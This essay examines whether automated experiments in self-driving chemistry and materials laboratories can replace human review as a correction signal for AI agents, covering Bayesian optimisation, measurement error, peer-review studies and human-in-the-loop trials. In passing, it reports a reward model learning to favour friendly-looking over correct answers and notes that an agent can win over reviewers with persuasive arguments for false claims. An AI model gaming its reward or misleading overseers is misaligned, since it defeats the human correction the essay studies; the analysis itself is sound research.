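# Can automated experiments replace human review as a correction signal for AI?

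## How a closed-loop laboratory works and what human review does in it

In a closed-loop laboratory, also called a self-driving or autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run and measure it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. These laboratories grow thin films, mix battery electrolytes, tune chemical reactions and make proteins, though most are built for only one of these jobs. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three parts: automated instruments, AI that decides on experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the machines and manages the data.

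For years, the software that chose the experiments was a statistical optimiser that a specialist had set up for a single problem. Now it is often an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal and is usually built on a language model. An agent can write the control code, interpret the measurements and propose what to study next. People used to do those jobs and check each other's work. If an agent does them instead, and experimental results reveal whenever it is wrong, some of that checking may be unnecessary. How much depends on which errors the results can reveal and what the people were checking for.

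Closed-loop laboratories are older than language models. The robot scientist Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in 2009. ARES, the Autonomous Research System, later grew carbon nanotubes under conditions chosen by its own planner, and by 2020 a mobile robot in Liverpool was carrying samples between instruments. Two more systems followed in 2023: the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, and Coscientist, an agent built on GPT-4 that designed and ran chemical reactions. GPT-5 has since guided six rounds of protein-making experiments in a cloud laboratory.

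### One turn of the loop

RAISE is an automated platform that mixes liquids and measures how well they wet a surface. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, gave a language-model agent the job of finding a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets meet the surface at an angle of 65°. One cycle goes like this:

1. The software chooses a recipe: so much ethanol, so much detergent. The set of recipes that it is able to propose is its search space.
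2. The robot makes the mixture.
3. A camera photographs a droplet of it against a backlight.
4. Image-processing software traces the droplet's outline and converts it into an angle. This angle is the score, the number that the laboratory returns and the agent tries to improve, here by bringing it close to 65°.
5. The recipe and its angle join the data set, and the software updates its predictions for the recipes it has not tried.
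6. The software chooses again.

RAISE can measure about one droplet a minute. The same agent also ran a chemistry platform that produced results roughly once an hour, and the loop continued overnight.

The software in step 4 can get the droplet's angle wrong, and the optimiser receives only that angle. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, point out that laboratories often infer the score instead of measuring it, for example by estimating purity from an X-ray pattern or how easily charge moves from an electrical reading. They add that defining the score sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm, since the algorithm can only optimise the quantity it receives.

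The term "closed" also slightly overstates the automation. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that the loop often leaves out restocking and maintenance, which people still do.

### Choosing the next experiment

The laboratory usually chooses its next recipe by Bayesian optimisation, which suits laboratories because it needs few experiments. A surrogate model predicts the score of every untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then combines the two into a priority, and the laboratory runs the recipe with the highest priority.

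The surrogate is normally a Gaussian process, a statistical model built on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results. Its uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has already measured and grows with distance from them.

The simplest acquisition function to work through by hand is the upper confidence bound:

priority = predicted score + κ × uncertainty

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and κ sets its size. Suppose the score is the yield of a reaction. Candidate A has a predicted yield of 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and candidate B has a predicted yield of 65 with an uncertainty of 6. With κ = 1, A scores 72 and B scores 71, so the laboratory runs A. With κ = 2, A scores 74 and B scores 77, so it runs B. The choice switches at κ = 1.25, above which the laboratory explores instead of refining what already looks good. Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest a larger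 κ early in a campaign, or where missing a distant good region would be a serious loss. They also describe a laboratory that used the rule to grow carbon nanotubes. It searched over temperature and three gas settings, and found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

Another common rule, expected improvement, calculates the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best yield so far is 70, A scores slightly higher than B, at 0.80 against 0.68. If the best is 72, B scores higher, at 0.36 against 0.17, because both candidates are predicted to fall short of 72 and B's prediction is more uncertain, which leaves more room for a higher yield.

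Suppose the laboratory runs B and gets 58. The optimiser lowers its predictions for B and its neighbours, the uncertainty around them shrinks, and A is probably the next experiment. The optimiser's estimate for B was too high, and the measurement brought it down without anyone having to check the result. The measurement is a correction signal, meaning information that shows an agent it is wrong and moves it towards the truth.

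A closed-loop laboratory works only as well as its measurements. In the standard model, the measured score equals the true response plus random scatter, with no term for a consistent error such as a camera that always reads four degrees high.

### What language-model agents add

To use a Bayesian optimiser, somebody has to define the search space, connect the optimiser to the machines, decide how to record a failed run, and notice when the campaign has gone off course. Agents can do much of this work. In the system Möller and colleagues built, the main agent has a specialist sub-agent write a program that runs the loop, then intervenes only when something needs interpretation or repair.

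The droplet campaign shows why this matters. The first version of the program recorded every failed run as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. Early on, the optimiser proposed a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make from its stock solutions, so the program entered 180°. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, the camera twice failed to return an angle for mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best recipes found up to then, and the program entered 180° for those as well. The Bayesian optimisation was working correctly, but it steered away from the most promising region because the data included three 180° values that were not measurements.

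The agent reviewed the results and identified the fault in the record-keeping. It proposed treating a failed measurement as missing data and restarting from the 18 valid observations. The operator approved, and the remaining runs finished without problems. An optimiser alone could not have found the fault or proposed the fix. But it was the experimentalist, not the agent, who found that the camera had failed because the backlight had shifted slightly and the software could no longer trace the droplet's edge.

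Agents have not so far clearly improved the search itself. In a five-day campaign on a light-driven reaction, the same system raised the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign, also using Bayesian optimisation, reached 71% in 50 experiments, and 64% on the same budget for consumables. The agent's campaign cost 13% less, mainly because it stopped sooner. It saved specialist labour and starting material.

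The evidence is mixed on whether the language model should pick the experiments. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, found that a hybrid of language model and Bayesian optimiser beat the optimiser alone on two benchmark problems. But in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave agents shuffled results, so that each experiment came back with another experiment's outcome, and the agents did no worse than before. The agents were relying on what they had learned in training, and the experiments were not correcting them. The models were older, but the test is still useful because experiments can correct an agent only if it uses the results. One remedy is to send the results through a statistical model, which has to respond to them. *Compressing the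 Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a laboratory built this way, partly so that its builders can measure how much the feedback changes the choice of experiments.

### Random error, systematic error and drift

Measurements go wrong in ways that call for different remedies, and a fuller version of the standard equation keeps them apart:

measured score = true value + systematic error + random error

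Random error makes some measurements come out too high and others too low. Averaging n replicates, which are repeats of the same experiment, divides this error by the square root of n. If single yields scatter by 3 points, the average of nine scatters by 1 point.

Replicates matter more in a closed loop than in ordinary laboratory work, because the loop selects for high readings and some readings are high by luck. If twenty equally good recipes are each measured once with a scatter of 3 points, the highest reading will on average be about 5.6 points too high. An agent that builds on that recipe is pursuing an advantage that doesn't exist. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) reports an example from a simulated formulation task with noisy results. One agent settled on the recipe with the luckiest score and kept testing small changes to it, all of which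 looked like failures. It finished with the worst result of the three agents tested. All three had tools that could model the noise, but none adopted modelling as a strategy. Lucky readings mislead human experimenters too, which is why they replicate measurements. In a battery study that Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe, the researchers tested each of their top formulations in five separate cells, because supposedly identical cells varied so much.

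Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so replicates don't reveal it. A camera that reads angles four degrees too high will do so in every replicate. A laboratory can detect this kind of error by running a control, a sample whose correct result is already known, alongside the others. If the laboratory knows the angle that pure water forms on its surface, and today's reading is four degrees off, the measurement is probably at fault. But a control only reveals errors that also affect the control itself, so pure water won't show that the camera misreads mixtures that foam.

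A stronger check is a reference measurement, which is an independent and more trustworthy measurement of what people care about, kept out of the agent's reach. RAISE's developers compared it with the conventional instrument for contact angles. Accuracy was similar, which is reassuring about systematic error. RAISE's readings also varied 20 to 62% less, depending on the surface, which indicates less random error. Both findings were needed because they concern different kinds of error.

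Drift is a slow change in an instrument, reagent or room that shifts results without any change in the thing studied. Lamps dim, solvents take up water, and a sample's real temperature moves away from the heater's set point. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats drift as the default condition of a laboratory. Drift is a particular problem in a closed loop because an optimiser tries its better recipes later in the campaign, so an instrument that drifts upwards produces a curve that looks like learning. Running the same control at intervals distinguishes drift from learning, because the control's result should stay flat. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend periodic reference experiments for this purpose.

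These remedies are ordinary, and a machine can carry out most of them. But according to Canty and colleagues, only a fraction of self-driving laboratories build in repeated validation experiments to guard against systematic error or report how repeatable their benchmark results are. The field has no standards for such checks and does not reward them.

### What people check

Human review is a person's check of a plan, a run, a data analysis or a published claim, with the power to reject or change it. Whatever replaces it would have to answer three questions:

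- Was the experiment run as specified?
- What do the data show?
- Is the resulting claim true, new and worth having?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A laboratory can run the wrong experiment and analyse it perfectly, or run the right experiment, read the data correctly, and rediscover a known result.

Before an experiment starts, people do most of their checking that it will run as specified. On the light-driven chemistry platform, the agent first wrote out each request in a form that the operator could inspect. The control software would not start until a technician certified that the right vials were in the right places. Software already does some of this checking well. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the lamp had only five settings. The agent found this in the platform's live description of itself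 and planned accordingly. Lee and colleagues describe a camera system that catches missing pipette tips and wrong liquid levels during a run. These checks have definite right answers because they compare the machine with its specification. Software has more trouble establishing whether a bottle contains what its label says, which is why a technician checks the vials.

Deciding what the data show usually requires checking the raw data behind the score. The first experiment in the same campaign returned a yield of zero, and the automatic analysis marked the result as valid. A zero could mean that the reaction had failed, or that the software had missed the product's peak in the spectrum. The operator told the agent to investigate. It retrieved the raw spectrum, estimated the noise, confirmed that the instrument had run the intended procedure, and found no peak where the product should have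 been, so the zero was real. The agent investigated competently, but it was a person who had found the number suspicious. The agent also ran a monitor that flagged zero yields and would halt the campaign after five in a row. This automates a little of that suspicion, but it allows five possibly bad results before the campaign stops.

Colleagues judge the claim and, for published research, so do peer reviewers, outside scientists who read a manuscript for a journal and advise whether to publish it. Reviewers consider whether the conclusion follows from the data, whether it is new, and whether it matters. They rarely visit the laboratory or repeat the experiment, so peer review is a poor way to discover that a backlight has moved. Passing peer review also establishes less than readers tend to assume. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) sorts the evidence on AI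 agents by what each kind of source can support. According to the paper, a peer-reviewed physical experiment can establish that something is feasible and how it behaved in the apparatus described, but not how the system would perform when running unattended repeatedly or on other instruments.

Experiments seem least able to settle the "worth having" part of the third question. The droplet campaign never reached 65°. Its best mixture came to 67.8°, and the agent sensibly concluded that the two ingredients probably could not do better. More droplets would not show whether anyone has a use for a liquid with that angle, or whether 65° was the right target. In the chemistry campaign, the operator first asked for a high yield under environmentally sparing conditions and later dropped the second aim. The agent easily applied all its data to the new goal, but it had no measurement for judging which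 goal was better. Chen and colleagues list defining the objective among the jobs for which many laboratories still need people, along with changing constraints, approving batches of experiments, and recovering when one failure causes others.

All this attention takes time. The chemistry campaign took 69 turns of conversation with the operator, three for every valid experiment. Möller and colleagues also cite a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 person-hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes for each. The language model's reasoning took about an hour, and its experiments ran at twice the rate. At that speed, a person who must approve every step soon limits how fast the laboratory can work.

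## The case that experiments can do the correcting

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs to train AI on results from the company's own laboratory. Lila Sciences is doing much the same across biology, chemistry and materials. Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots ran GPT-5's protein experiments, and Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, share these companies' view that AI needs contact with the physical world to get science right. The companies have raised hundreds of millions of dollars on this idea, so their confidence alone is weak evidence for it.

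Periodic wrote in its launch statement, "New knowledge is created when ideas are found to be consistent with reality" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025). King made the same point in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026): "You can't just think about science and get the right answer."

None of these researchers quite argues that human review can go. Hector Zenil comes closest. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), he predicts systems that do science "without a scientist in the loop", though he and his co-authors still prefer collaboration between people and machines. Ross King's team checked Adam's findings by hand. The argument below goes further than most of these researchers do, using their reasons and a few they leave implicit to make the strongest case for letting experiments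 replace reviewers.

### Experiments are hard to persuade

1. An agent can win over a reviewer with a confident, well-written argument for a false claim.
2. A physical result depends on the sample and the apparatus, whatever the agent believes and however well it argues.

So an experiment can correct an agent even when its argument would have persuaded a reviewer.

Fedus supports this with the history of ChatGPT, which he recounts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. OpenAI had people choose between pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and then trained the chatbot to score well with that model. The early versions were poor at mathematics because the reward model had learned to favor answers that looked friendly and helpful, whether or not they were right. Models improved at mathematics and programming once developers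 could score them with automatic checks for correctness.

This is a good reason to distrust human approval as a training signal, but a weaker reason to distrust scientific review, because choosing the nicer of two chatbot answers is much easier than checking an experiment.

Periodic wants a similar check for matter. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026), a Chinese report on a more recent interview with Fedus, compares this with mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. No such program can determine whether an alloy will crack at high temperature, so somebody has to heat it. Lila makes the same comparison in *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* and calls its automated laboratories "the world's largest verifier for science".

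Cubuk's example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The record at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, or −138°C. Periodic's system succeeds if it makes a material that superconducts at a higher temperature, and a persuasive argument can't substitute for that result. Cubuk calls this kind of signal "hard to hack". Periodic's investor a16z goes further in *Investing in Periodic Labs*, saying that once you have made the material, "you know definitively whether you were right".

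That last claim is too strong, because although what happens inside the material is independent of the agent, the score also depends on instruments and software. In September 2026, Periodic released Periodic Neon, a model that interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which scientists use to work out what a powder contains. It beats GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark. In a laboratory that uses such a model, the score depends partly on an AI system's interpretation. The score can still be used to correct the agent that proposed the experiment, provided the two systems don't make the same mistakes.

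### Experiments can be repeated

1. A single result may be a matter of luck.
2. Averaging enough repeats makes the random error as small as anyone needs.
3. A robotic laboratory can repeat an experiment at will.

So the laboratory can find out for itself whether a result was luck.

The published literature offers no such remedy. One of Periodic's engineers looked up a physical property and found reported values that differed by many orders of magnitude. Fedus argues that a model trained on those values can only reproduce the spread. Reviewing the old papers more carefully might eliminate a few bad values, but measuring the property again is the obvious way to find the right one. Journals also rarely publish negative results, which an automated laboratory records routinely.

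Some laboratories can repeat experiments quickly. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. King's next robot scientist, Genesis, will run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment in parallel each day, according to Wigner Research Centre for Physics' *The Automation of Science* (2025).

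Human judgement is noisy too, and harder to repeat. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In both trials, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

An agent can repeat some experiments more freely than others. Suppose yields from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the agent wants to know whether one recipe beats another by 1 point. It needs about 72 runs of each recipe, or 144 in all, before a 1-point gap is twice the standard error of the difference. At one result a minute, that takes under two and a half hours. At one an hour, it takes six days, and few laboratories would spend that long checking for so small a difference.

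Correction by experiment is harder still in biomedicine. Checking a candidate answer in mathematics takes almost no time or money, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partially informative. Repeating a test also doesn't remove systematic error, so researchers can become very confident in a wrong number even with the fastest laboratory.

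### Important errors surface later

1. Scientists and agents build later experiments on earlier conclusions.
2. If an earlier conclusion is wrong in a way that matters, the experiments built on it will fail or give surprising results.
3. The agent can trace the failure back to the false conclusion.

So the laboratory eventually corrects its important errors without a reviewer.

Periodic's plans rely on something like this. Fedus says that when a simulator's results differ from the laboratory's, the company will trust the experiment and correct for the simulator's error. Cubuk describes high-temperature superconductivity as a goal that contains many smaller ones, such as making materials automatically and identifying what has been made. If the laboratory keeps misidentifying its powders, later work that uses them ought to go wrong.

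Even if each experiment is a weak check, many of them together can expose most false conclusions. Suppose each experiment that relies on a false conclusion has an independent 20% chance of exposing it. After ten such experiments, the chance that the error has survived is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

But the calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If all ten experiments use the same faulty camera, they may all repeat the original mistake. The calculation also assumes that somebody builds on the false conclusion, which is likely for a false success and unlikely for a false failure. For example, later droplet experiments were unlikely to expose the false 180° readings because the optimiser was avoiding those recipes.

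Tracing the failure is difficult as well. When a predicted superconductor doesn't superconduct, the theory may be wrong, the powder may be impure, or the furnace may have run cold. The experiment shows that something is wrong, but finding out what usually takes further experiments.

An error can matter even if it never surfaces in an experiment. A drug with a rare side effect could pass every later laboratory experiment and still hurt people. Defending the argument by saying that an error which never surfaces can't have mattered makes the conclusion true by definition.

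### People cannot keep up

1. Human review takes a certain amount of time for each experiment.
2. Automated laboratories run far more experiments than people have time to review.

So a laboratory that waits for human review must either slow down or leave most of its work unreviewed.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5's protein campaign tested more than 36,000 reaction designs. If each review took five minutes, one person would need 3,000 hours, or 75 forty-hour weeks, to review 36,000 designs. At the same pace, keeping up with Recursion's top rate of experiments would take more than 4,500 full-time reviewers.

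Five minutes is probably an underestimate. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, reviewing the protein designs would take 5,700 hours. People are already struggling with the results. According to 机器之心, Fedus recalls that soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers said they could not make sense of so much data and needed help.

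The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that somebody must review each experiment separately. Reviewing the 580 plates of protein designs at five minutes a plate would take about 48 hours. A reviewer could also check a random sample of designs. If 1% of the designs have a fault, a sample of 300 will include at least one faulty design about 95% of the time, and would take 25 hours to review. Sampling works well for common faults, such as a wrong concentration throughout a batch, but badly for a fault that affects three reactions in 36,000. So the arithmetic rules out reviewing every experiment separately, but people could still review whole plates or samples.

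### How many errors do human reviewers catch?

To replace human reviewers, experiments only need to be at least as good at finding errors, and reviewers of scientific papers are not very good at it.

The cleanest evidence comes from studies that plant known errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers mention. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. The study was designed to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference.

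*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none. The trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to about 3 major errors per paper, according to the summary in *Keep calm and carry on*. Training doesn't seem to solve this. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

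These figures are for one reviewer, and journals usually use two or three. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-four chance of noticing any given error, three will catch about 58% of errors. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice, but a panel still catches many more than a single reviewer does.

AI reviewers appear to do better on similar tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers, while the weakest caught under 5%. The papers and errors differ from those in the medical trials, so these numbers don't show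 how much better AI is. Litvak did not count false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors.

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The AI reviewers may have benefited from a limit of five criticisms per paper, since the human reviews averaged nearly nine.

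The human reviewers' one clear advantage was the variety of their criticisms. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for pairs of people, so another AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than another person would.

These results complicate the argument from speed, because a laboratory that finds human review too slow could use AI reviewers, which are quick and cheap. But an AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, and it judges the agent's account of the work, whereas a physical result does not depend on that account.

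Repeating a study also has an advantage over only reading the paper. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, he had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that the authors might have left out unfavourable results. A reader can at best notice that the statement is missing, while somebody who repeats the study may discover that the effect isn't there.

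The planted-error studies make peer review look like a low standard to beat. But they tested people reading finished manuscripts, so they don't measure how often a technician notices the wrong vial or an operator asks to see the raw data behind a suspicious zero. Those checks may be much better or much worse than peer review at catching errors.

### Which premises can be tested?

Few would dispute that a material behaves the same way whatever the agent believes. A laboratory can investigate whether the score reflects that behaviour by sending a random selection of samples for reference measurements. It can also test whether the agent changes its mind in response to the score, as Gupta and colleagues showed with their shuffled results.

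The cost of repeating an experiment is easy to measure, and it varies so much between fields that a single figure would be useless. The time that review takes can also be measured, but how much of the work people should review is a decision about acceptable risk. That depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, which differs between a detergent and a drug.

The claim that later experiments expose earlier errors most needs testing, because much of the case depends on it and the companies offer little direct evidence for it. The method Godlee and colleagues used on manuscripts would work here. An experimenter could plant false successes and false failures in a laboratory's records, let the agent continue, and count how many it finds and how many experiments it wastes before finding them. Human reviewers could examine the same records for a direct comparison.

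## The case that people must still review

The view that human review is still necessary has a strong and a limited version. In the strong version, no result corrects anything until someone competent has interpreted it. In the limited version, an agent can learn from many results by itself, but people must set its goals, approve irreversible actions, and judge its claims. Someone who accepts only the limited version could leave a laboratory running overnight, while the strong version would require a person to discard the laboratory's conclusions or at least check them in the morning.

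### Which assumption failed?

The strong version starts from a point that the French physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. Nobody can test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction out of it, a scientist also has to assume that the sample is pure, the instrument works and the software reads the instrument correctly. If H is the hypothesis and A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions, then:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → prediction

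If the prediction fails, at least one of the statements in the brackets is false, but logic can't identify which.

Probability can help an agent interpret a missing signal, provided the agent already has a view about the instrument. Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis a 60% chance of being true, and the predicted signal appears only if the hypothesis is true and the spectrometer works. If the agent is 90% sure the spectrometer works, a missing signal lowers the hypothesis's probability from 60% to 13%. If the agent is only 50% sure, the probability falls to 43%. The difference comes entirely from how much the agent trusted the spectrometer beforehand, since the reading is the same in both cases.

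Duhem thought that scientists settle such cases by "good sense", which he thought no one could reduce to rules. A defender of the strong version can add that good sense comes from years of lab work. But Duhem's argument shows only that results need interpretation, not that a person must interpret them, since an AI agent can also doubt a spectrometer and run a control.

In a trial at the University of Liverpool, chemists caught a measurement error that was hidden from the language model choosing the experiments. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues describe the trial in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. The model chose recipes for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen, and the best recipes made so much hydrogen that they saturated the detector, which made its readings unreliable. The chemists noticed because peaks in the raw traces had split in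 two. The model received only the area under each peak, so its data did not show the split. The campaign had run 320 experiments by the time the chemists cut the illumination from 60 minutes to 15 and told the model why.

This supports the strong version less than it first appears to, because the model might have spotted the problem if it had received the traces. Möller and colleagues conclude from their campaigns that agents need camera frames and raw analytical records as well as scores. Providing these would help, but somebody still has to decide which records to connect.

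### The experimenter's regress

An agent that doubts its instrument can test it, but the sociologist Harry Collins argued that such tests can be circular, a problem he called the experimenter's regress. In Franklin's (1999) summary in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct result. When the correct result is already known, scientists can check the instrument against it. For example, a thermometer that reads 80°C in boiling water at sea level is broken. The circularity arises when scientists build an instrument to look for something nobody has observed.

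Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that his large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Whether their detectors were worse than Weber's depended on whether there were any waves to find, which was the question the groups had built them to answer. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins held that calibration alone can't break this circle and that an agreement from outside the experiment does.

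If Collins is right, having a technician in the laboratory would not be enough either, because the agent and the technician would both need a scientific community to argue with.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration gives scientists good reason to trust an instrument before they know what it will find. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis detected the pulses better than his did. Weber could answer that real waves might not resemble the pulses. But the critics had also analysed their own data with his method and still found no waves. None of these checks was conclusive, but anyone who still believed in Weber's waves would need a separate excuse for each. Franklin's argument seems the stronger one.

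The regress also matters less in a typical closed-loop laboratory than it did for Weber. A laboratory that measures droplets can use water as a control, and one that looks for better superconductors can check its apparatus on existing ones. These controls don't show whether the instrument works as well on a strange new sample, and Weber raised roughly the same doubt about the pulses.

### Which checks can a machine do alone?

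Calibration is one of several strategies that Franklin describes in an encyclopedia entry, *Experiment in Physics*. Machines can already carry out some of them:

- **Calibrating on a known phenomenon.** A robot can run controls all night, once somebody has chosen controls that resemble the samples.
- **Looking for something that should be there anyway.** When the agent on the light-driven chemistry platform investigated its zero yield, it found a strong signal from a different fluorine compound in the spectrum. That is good evidence that the spectrometer was working and the product really was missing.
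- **Statistical arguments.** Software can calculate how often chance alone would produce a result.
- **Confirming the result by a different method.** A machine can do this if the laboratory owns a second instrument that doesn't share the first one's faults. Many laboratories don't.

Eliminating every other plausible explanation is the hardest strategy to automate, because the agent first has to think of those explanations. In 2023, a Korean team reported that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Its resistance dropped sharply, but the drop came from an impurity, copper sulphide. Repeating the measurement on the same sample would have produced the same drop, so somebody had to suspect the impurity to find the mistake.

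*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem at Cornell. The team's system heats thin films with a laser and identifies the resulting crystals from X-ray patterns. Above about 700°C, bismuth oxide melted and then solidified with its crystals lined up, which made many of the expected X-ray peaks disappear and the automatic labels less reliable. An expert had to mark the affected region. The researchers add that software could handle such films during a run if somebody anticipated them.

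Language models can produce long lists of possible explanations, perhaps longer than a tired chemist would. How often the right one is on the list is an empirical question, and the answer will probably change as models improve. For now, outsiders still find things that a laboratory and its own staff have missed, as when chemists alleged "systematic errors all the way through" the A-Lab's report of new materials, according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*

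### Keeping people only at chosen points

The limited version is more popular. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do the large-scale exploration, execution and optimisation, while people frame the problems, exercise critical judgement and take responsibility.

The case for human review is clearest when an action is irreversible. An experiment corrects an agent only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action started a fire. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a false sentence is merely undesirable, while a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Software can block some of these commands. The chemistry platform that Möller and colleagues used rejects any request that conflicts with the robot's current state or stated limits.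 But an automatic block covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, and Möller and colleagues want explicit human authorisation as well.

*The Chemical Imitation Game* illustrates goals with the example of a medicinal chemist, who asks whether a molecule is affordable to make, how the body will break it down, and whether it is new enough to patent. Newer systems estimate some of these things, as the paper acknowledges, but somebody still has to decide how much extra cost a safer molecule is worth.

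People can also judge claims before anyone tests them. *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes how Google's Co-Scientist agent proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. A panel of 30 experts assessed the proposals, and three of the five drugs then tested in the laboratory were active against the disease. This is encouraging for the agent and the panel together, but without testing the drugs the experts passed over, we can't tell how much the panel contributed.

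Choosing the right test matters most in biomedicine. In an August 2026 review, Zitnik and her co-authors contrast the field's slow, costly and only partly informative tests with the cheap checks of mathematics. Those checks have let systems score huge numbers of candidates and improve on bounds that had stood for decades. In biology, an agent may have to reason over days or months before it learns whether it was right. They also describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

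One such test may establish little. Suppose that one candidate drug in ten works, and that a laboratory test passes 70% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A single pass raises the chance that a drug works from 10% to 21%. Raising it to about 95% takes six passes in a row from independent tests. At a month per test, that is half a year for one drug.

The argument that people cannot keep up also depends on how long each experiment takes. An hour of expert review seriously delays a robot that measures a droplet every minute, but adds little to a test that takes a month. Zitnik and her co-authors propose a division of labour that fits these differences in timing, in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue, and the AI continuously reviews hypotheses against the accumulating results and records which hypothesis led to which result.

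### What happened when people joined the loop

If human judgement is worth adding, closed loops should do better with it than without it. Several groups have compared loops with and without human judgement, though some of the comparisons are fairly indirect.

Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, tested a system that maps which crystal structures form in alloys with different proportions of iron, gallium and palladium. A user can draw a boundary between two structures on the map, or outline a region that should have a single structure, and the software combines the drawing with its own predictions. In each simulated trial, the software received stored measurements of five random alloys and then predicted the whole map. The score measured agreement with the true map, with 1 being perfect.

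| Human input | Median score over 500 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| A drawn boundary | 0.53 |
| A drawn region | 0.56 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small, and the boundary made the maps slightly worse. The drawings were also close to the known answer, which a scientist studying a new alloy wouldn't have. But the trial tested only one drawing of each kind, at one early stage, so better-placed advice might do more.

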